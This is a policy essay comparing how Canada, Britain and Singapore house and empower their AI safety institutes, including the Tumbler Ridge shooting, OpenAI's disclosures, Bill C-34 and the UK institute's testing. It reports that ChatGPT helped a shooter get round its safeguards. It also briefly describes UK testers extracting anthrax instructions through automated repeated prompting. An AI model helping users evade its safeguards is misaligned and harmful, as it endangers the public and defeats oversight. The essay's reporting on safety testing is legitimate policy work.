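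The commission would have far stronger powers than the institute. It could hold hearings and compel companies to produce witnesses and documents, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34*. Fines could reach C$20 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* gives a lower limit for administrative penalties). But the government would first have to appoint the commission's members, set the number of users above which a service is covered, and consult the public on regulations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step that depends on those details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The bill had not yet become law when Osler examined it in September.

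### Certification and public evaluations

In the June strategy the government also promised a Canada Trusted AI Certification, a mark to help consumers recognise AI products that meet federal standards. Shoppers would learn more from this mark than from Singapore's accreditation of testers, but it is riskier for the government, which people would blame if a certified chatbot caused harm. Products also change quickly, so a chatbot's certificate could be out of date as soon as its developer replaced the model, unless the developer had to have the chatbot retested.

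The government has not explained who would do the testing. The institute would be a natural choice for writing the tests, but it is small and could hardly check every product on the market. Canada might have to approve private firms first, as Singapore has done.

The institute could publish the promised evaluations sooner, since it can already test models that are on sale. If it published scores for named models, consumers and government buyers could compare them, and developers would have a commercial reason to fix weaknesses. It could do this without a new law or a company's permission. The NRC has shown more than enough ability to test ChatGPT's answers to people in crisis, in English and French, though such a test would not show when OpenAI contacts the police.

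### The missing report

By 3 December 2026, nine months after Solomon's request, the institute had not published any report on OpenAI. The first detailed account of the shooter's chats came in September from the American magazine Mother Jones. Its reporter Mark Follman wrote that he had reviewed "significant portions" of them, and that ChatGPT had helped the shooter get round its safeguards. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. As of March, OpenAI had given the second account to the police but had not shared the chats with the government.

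In March, British Columbia announced a coroner's inquest that will consider the role of AI and may provide further answers. Coroners can usually summon witnesses, but compelling a company based in San Francisco may be hard. The province's attorney general said only that she hoped OpenAI would take part.

Meanwhile, Solomon turned to international rules. On 18 September he brought together ministers from like-minded countries, and four days later he was discussing a "technology stability board" with the G7, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would evaluate AI models before release. It is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system and makes recommendations, so a close copy would still depend on governments to make companies comply. In December Solomon called the need urgent but didn't directly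 answer when reporters asked whether the board would definitely be set up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

When Canada joined a non-binding declaration on AI safety, one critic suggested that anyone who wanted to know how well voluntary standards work should "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, 2026).

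### Law, staff or consent

In April 2026 the immediate obstacle was that the institute needed OpenAI's consent. It was negotiating over what it would receive and could not compel OpenAI to share anything. Political pressure partly made up for this. OpenAI offered new commitments 16 days after the shooting, but it could carry these out by itself and describe them in its own words. Letting outsiders inspect its methods took longer and was probably harder to agree to.

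OpenAI could withhold consent only because Canadian law gave the institute no right to the information. If it had, the two sides would still have argued about trade secrets and users' privacy, but the dispute would have been about how the institute should protect the material, not whether it would get it. The United Kingdom has the same problem, although its institute is much larger. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British regulation. More staff would not have removed the obstacle Canada met in April.

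Staffing may have limited the institute later. ISED and the NRC share only about C$4.6 million a year of the institute's original budget, and the task needed people who understand threats of violence, policing and mental health. OpenAI had brought in outside experts on all three. The institute's published work covers testing language models and agents, so it would probably have needed help from the police or universities. CIFAR's network could have supplied psychologists and lawyers, but there is no sign that the government asked it to.

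The institute may also have finished its work and given it to Solomon privately. He had asked for advice to his office, which does not have to be public. A private report could have helped him decide what to ask of OpenAI or the G7, but it would not have given the public the accountability he promised in April. In July the institute advised evaluators to be open by default and withhold only sensitive details, so it could have published at least a summary.

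If Parliament passes Bill C-34, the Digital Safety Commission will be able to demand some of the information that the institute had to negotiate for. The institute would not automatically see it, because the commission would be a separate, independent body. The two would need an agreement on sharing companies' documents before the institute's scientists could help interpret them.

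## Arguments for and against placing the institute in the research system

By every public account, the Canadian government negotiated with OpenAI and CIFAR's professors had no part in it, so the slow pace of those talks is not a good argument against handing an AI safety institute to researchers. Researchers, ministers and policy analysts have made better arguments for and against a research host. The British institute is the most useful check on these arguments because it has been inside a ministry since it opened.

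### The British institute in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as "a startup in the government". Its budget is £66 million a year (about S$113 million at October's exchange rate), which is more than 11 times the yearly average of the Digital Trust Centre's whole grant and roughly 11 times the Canadian institute's original yearly budget. It also has priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

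The institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, strategy and operations teams. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) gives a total of roughly 100 employees, which probably covers only technical staff.

Developers let the institute test leading models before release. It also claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models. Both could be true if companies explain their safeguards but keep their training methods secret.

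In May 2026, four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The institute's testers also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They pass such findings to the developers, who try to fix the weakness and report back.

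The institute's best-known test of 2026 was of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model. No other government body outside the United States received it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model in April. That spring it also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

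A 32-step test is hard because one failure can end the attack. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't retry, it will finish all 32 steps only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, that rises to about 72%. Building a realistic network for the test also takes engineers and computing that a C$100,000 Catalyst grant could hardly cover.

### Hiring scientists and letting them publish

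Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who direct CIFAR's programme, have made the main Canadian case for funding researchers where they already work. Lowey reported that Régis wanted to build a research community that included students who would later lead the field. Papernot added that more expertise among researchers would give regulators more people to consult. Many of the best scientists would not leave their university jobs for the civil service, but a grant programme can get some of the time of nearly all of them.

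The British institute has nevertheless hired well. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to join. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay long. A professor may work on the same problem for 20 years, but a CIFAR grant pays for only a small part of her research and doesn't make her available when a new model comes out.

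Freedom to publish is a stronger argument for a research host. Régis called for "independent, public research" on AI because companies spend far more on developing it than governments spend on studying its safety. Canada's history also makes scientists wary of working for the government. Under Stephen Harper, who lost power in 2015, federal scientists complained that they needed approval from communications staff before speaking to journalists. The British institute publishes a good deal but shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

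So far, though, government scientists have published the most detailed tests from Singapore and Canada. NRC and IMDA researchers named Cohere's model in an unflattering result, while the university centre in Singapore has not published the size of its grants. Whether a finding should be published often depends more on its subject than on the researchers' employer, since nobody should publish a reliable way to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot. The employer matters most when a finding is merely embarrassing, because a professor can publish it without asking anyone, while an official may need permission.

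### Distance from ministers

British governments have long accepted the Haldane principle, under which experts rather than ministers decide which research proposals to fund. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, is part of a government department. When the institute changed its name in February 2025, Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported complaints that "security" covers fewer concerns than "safety".

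The institute tested career advice for bias early on, and critics later feared it would neglect that subject. CIFAR is funding work on bias against Nigerian Pidgin. A Canadian minister who disliked that project would have to wait for the grant to end or interfere with a competition that officials are not supposed to run.

Distance from ministers protects researchers less when ministers control new money, such as the C$2 million for cyber defence that Solomon gave the Canadian institute. Ministers can also use an institute for political cover. When Solomon was asked in September 2026 whether AI posed an existential risk, he avoided a direct answer and cited the institute's new C$50 million as evidence of action, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

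However, advisers who work at a distance from ministers may find it harder to get their attention. Britain's AI Security Institute advertises "direct lines to No. 10" in its job notice *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

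On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter. It warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The next day Burnham cited the letter to a committee of MPs and asked the institute to publish it. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

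The letter may not have been the main reason for the committee. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an attack on the work and pensions ministry had just forced services offline. Still, scientists inside a ministry gave a blunt warning to a government that also wants growth from AI. Burnham made it public, but another prime minister might have kept it private. Professors could have published the same warning, but the prime minister probably would not have quoted it to MPs a day later.

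### Distance from companies

Araujo, Fort and Guest thought that being part of government had tied the first institutes more closely to the public interest and made capture by particular groups less likely. But they were comparing the institutes with industry-led bodies, not universities. A university has no duty to raise the country's AI adoption, while the Canadian government aims to raise it from roughly 12% to 60% by 2034, according to Mondaq's *Canada's New AI For All Strategy*.

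The Canadian government's growing conflict of interest is probably the best current argument for keeping part of the country's institute outside government. In autumn 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a C$1.6 billion federal investment in Cohere, Global News reported. That is 16 times the total the government has promised the safety institute. Officials who test Cohere's models will work for a government with a large financial interest in the company, while a professor with a CIFAR grant has less reason to be lenient.

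Research hosts have such ties too. CIFAR's co-directors planned to keep in touch with companies through the three national AI institutes and to choose questions relevant to those companies. The Digital Trust Centre has a wider scope than most safety institutes and must balance safety against innovation and adoption, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*.

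The British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined, which dealt with one personal conflict of interest. The institute's dependence on companies for models is harder to remove, but it has not stopped the institute from finding fault. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

### Starting quickly and lasting

An existing centre can save time. In Singapore, IMDA could designate one in a day, but the designation did not add many AI safety specialists. Canada also used an existing research organisation, and still took 14 months to get from the budget to CIFAR's first grants. The British government had no existing centre, yet it set up a permanent institute about seven months after announcing its taskforce. Money and the prime minister's interest probably saved more time there than an existing host would have.

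Supporters of research hosts can also argue that universities outlast governments, since a new minister can close an office more easily than a university. But the British institute has so far survived three prime ministers from two parties, and its budget has grown, although its name and scope have changed. Canada's institute has been through a change of prime minister but not of governing party, and Singapore has had the same governing party since 1959, so neither country has tested whether a research host protects an institute from a hostile government.

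A contribution agreement should give CIFAR some protection, because the government would have to break a commitment to an outside body to end the programme early. That protection lasts only as long as the agreement. In Singapore, NTU will certainly continue after the Digital Trust Centre's current grant ends, but the centre's AI safety work might not.

### Academic questions and slow grants

Jade Leung told The New York Times that she worried about how fast the technology moves compared with institutions such as governments. Grant competitions are even slower. The British institute published its Mythos findings within six days of the model's announcement, while CIFAR took about four months to get from its first call to its first awards, before the research began.

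The two figures measure different jobs, though. Britain's AI Security Institute also uses grants for slow research, and says the Alignment Project it leads had chosen 60 projects by February 2026. Its own staff handle the urgent tests. Grants are a problem only for a country with too few staff to do that urgent work.

Academic reviewers may also favour work that is less useful to governments. Araujo and colleagues observed that the British and American institutes favoured practical problems over abstract ones, and that evaluations suit governments because officials can decide in advance what to do if a model fails. A government needs someone to run the same hacking test on each new model and report whether the score has risen. Few journals would publish the results for the tenth model, so a junior professor would be unwise to spend a year on them.

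CIFAR's rules partly address this criticism because they favour useful projects, but they don't pay anyone to repeat a test every few weeks. However, a team that tests a new launch every month may never have time for harder problems, such as the rare failures Jiang studies.

### Secrets, authority and responsibility

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told MPs that the government was building "deep capability in Government" through the British institute, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. One advantage of working inside government is access to secrets. Araujo and colleagues thought that government institutes might get sensitive information from other agencies that is unavailable to outsiders. The British institute employs people from the intelligence agencies, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director earlier in 2026, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. If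 testers find that a model can help with a particular weapon, they can ask these colleagues whether anyone is trying to build it.

A research host can do secret work if the government pays for secure buildings and vetted staff. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, for more than 60 years. But Los Alamos was a closed site, separate from the university's campuses and their foreign doctoral students. Neither NTU's centre nor CIFAR's programme has such a site, and adding one would remove much of the openness that makes a university attractive as a host.

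Being in a ministry has not given the British institute the right to demand models from developers. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment tests, and they wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused. When the government was asked in October 2025 about giving the institute binding powers, it described the institute's research and the role of existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In August 2026 Narayan said he would consider regulation to force testing if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In November Burnham was still asking companies to cooperate.

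Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Legal powers would guarantee it some access, but companies might then give it less informal help. Araujo and colleagues thought that the first institutes had moved faster because they had no regulatory duties. But Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that voluntary commitments don't work without regulators to follow them up. If he is right, an institute's host matters less than whether some other body can enforce the rules.

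Divided responsibility is a more serious objection to the arrangements in Singapore and Canada, where the body that signs an agreement may not employ the people who handle the data. A single host makes it clearer who must answer, although it does not guarantee an answer. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained to the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not confirmed the committee's July request for a meeting after almost two months. The committee knew whom to write to, but a Canadian MP with the same complaint would find no named director.

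### Is the host the cause?

The British institute differs from the other two in its host, but also in its money, staff, political backing and relations with developers. Comparing it only with Singapore and Canada can't show which of these matters. The American and Japanese institutes help because they combine the possible causes differently:

| Country | Host | Yearly money | Leading developer at home | Models before release |
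|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministry | £66 million | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| United States | Agency in a ministry | About US$10 million | Several | Yes |
| Japan | Agency under a ministry | Unclear | None | No, on Narayan's account |
| Canada | Ministry, NRC and CIFAR | C$10 million at first | None, though Cohere is a smaller developer | None announced |
| Singapore | IMDA and NTU | Part of a S$10 million grant, plus IMDA staff | None | None announced |

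The last column relies partly on Narayan, who said that Britain shared its access to unreleased models only with the United States. He has an interest in making his institute sound special, and developers may have private arrangements elsewhere. If he is right, the American centre shows that an institute can get models early on a small budget, and Japan's shows that having a government host is not enough to get them.

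Having a developer in the country fits the pattern better, since the American government can halt a release and the British one has Google DeepMind in London. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, also give their models to the British institute. Timing probably helps. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and these companies have now worked with the same testers for three years. Another country could also place its institute in a ministry, but it would not have this head start.

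An institute's host can explain the difference in access only if developers would trust officials with models that they would refuse to academics in the same country. Singapore and Canada allow a rough check, because each has both officials and academics on staff. Officials negotiated Singapore's agreement with Anthropic but got no priority access to models before release. NRC scientists, who are public employees, reached the models in their study of judges through a commercial service open to any customer. In both countries, government staff seem to have got no more access than academics. One case suggests that the host may matter. Anthropic gave Mythos to Canada's cyber centre, an intelligence body, although for defence rather than evaluation.

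Canada has little bargaining power, whichever body hosts its AI safety institute. At a meeting of policy specialists in Ottawa in June 2026, one adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser blamed Canada's lack of the right chips, which moving the institute to another host would not fix.

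Speed depends mostly on having staff whose main job is testing, and a research body can employ them too. Grant competitions would be slow even with the British institute's money, since extra money does little to shorten a call for proposals. But CIFAR could use the same money to employ full-time testers at Mila or Vector, who could probably work as fast as civil servants.

Moving the Canadian institute entirely into the ministry would not have closed the gap either. If it had spent its original budget in the same proportions as the British institute, it would have had about nine technical staff. They could have run useful tests of public models, but they could hardly have covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and persuasion while preparing for every new release.

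The choice of host is most likely to matter for getting advice to ministers. The British letter and Lee Wan Sie's several posts in Singapore both suggest that people inside government have an advantage. But personal standing can make up for being outside it. Although Yoshua Bengio is not a civil servant, he chairs a group of government advisers and his organisation won C$150 million from Ottawa.

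### Combining a government team with university partners

Many of the arguments for government and research hosts are compatible because they concern different jobs. Officials can test new models, handle secrets and warn ministers, while professors develop methods, train students and publish uncomfortable findings. Britain's AI Security Institute already works this way, doing its own research, running more than £15 million of grants and collaborating with outside teams. It says it also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, so even a strong government team relies on voluntary agreements with companies.

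Singapore and Canada also have mixed designs, at least on paper, so both governments avoided the weakest kind of research host, in which academics have to do everything. The political scientist David Guston calls organisations that answer to both politics and science "boundary organisations". The Digital Trust Centre fits that description fairly well because officials and professors share its committees. CIFAR's programme fits less well because the ministry has no known seat on its research council.

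Neither country has shown that work passes from one half of its institute to the other. In Britain, one organisation runs the tests and oversees the grants, so a tester who needs a better method can ask for research on it directly. An NRC scientist would have to go through the ministry or the NRC's seat on CIFAR's council, and then hope that a suitable researcher applied. This should be easier in Singapore, where IMDA and the centre already share the technical work, but none of the published tests identifies a method that came from one of the centre's grants.

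Merging the two halves would make that easier but would bring back the problems of a single government host, including the conflict over Cohere. As a smaller step, CIFAR could pay a few professors a retainer to be available for a fixed number of days a year, with security clearances arranged in advance, and the NRC could call on them when a new model came out. The professors would keep their university jobs and their right to publish their other work. Ten professors giving 20 days a year each would provide about as many working days as one full-time scientist, and the NRC could choose from 10 specialisms.

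The exchange could also start from the academic side. When Bei Jiang's first year ends in early 2027, the NRC could try her statistical method on a model it has already tested, to see whether the method finds failures that the ordinary test missed. This would need no new law or permission from a developer, as long as anyone could download the model.
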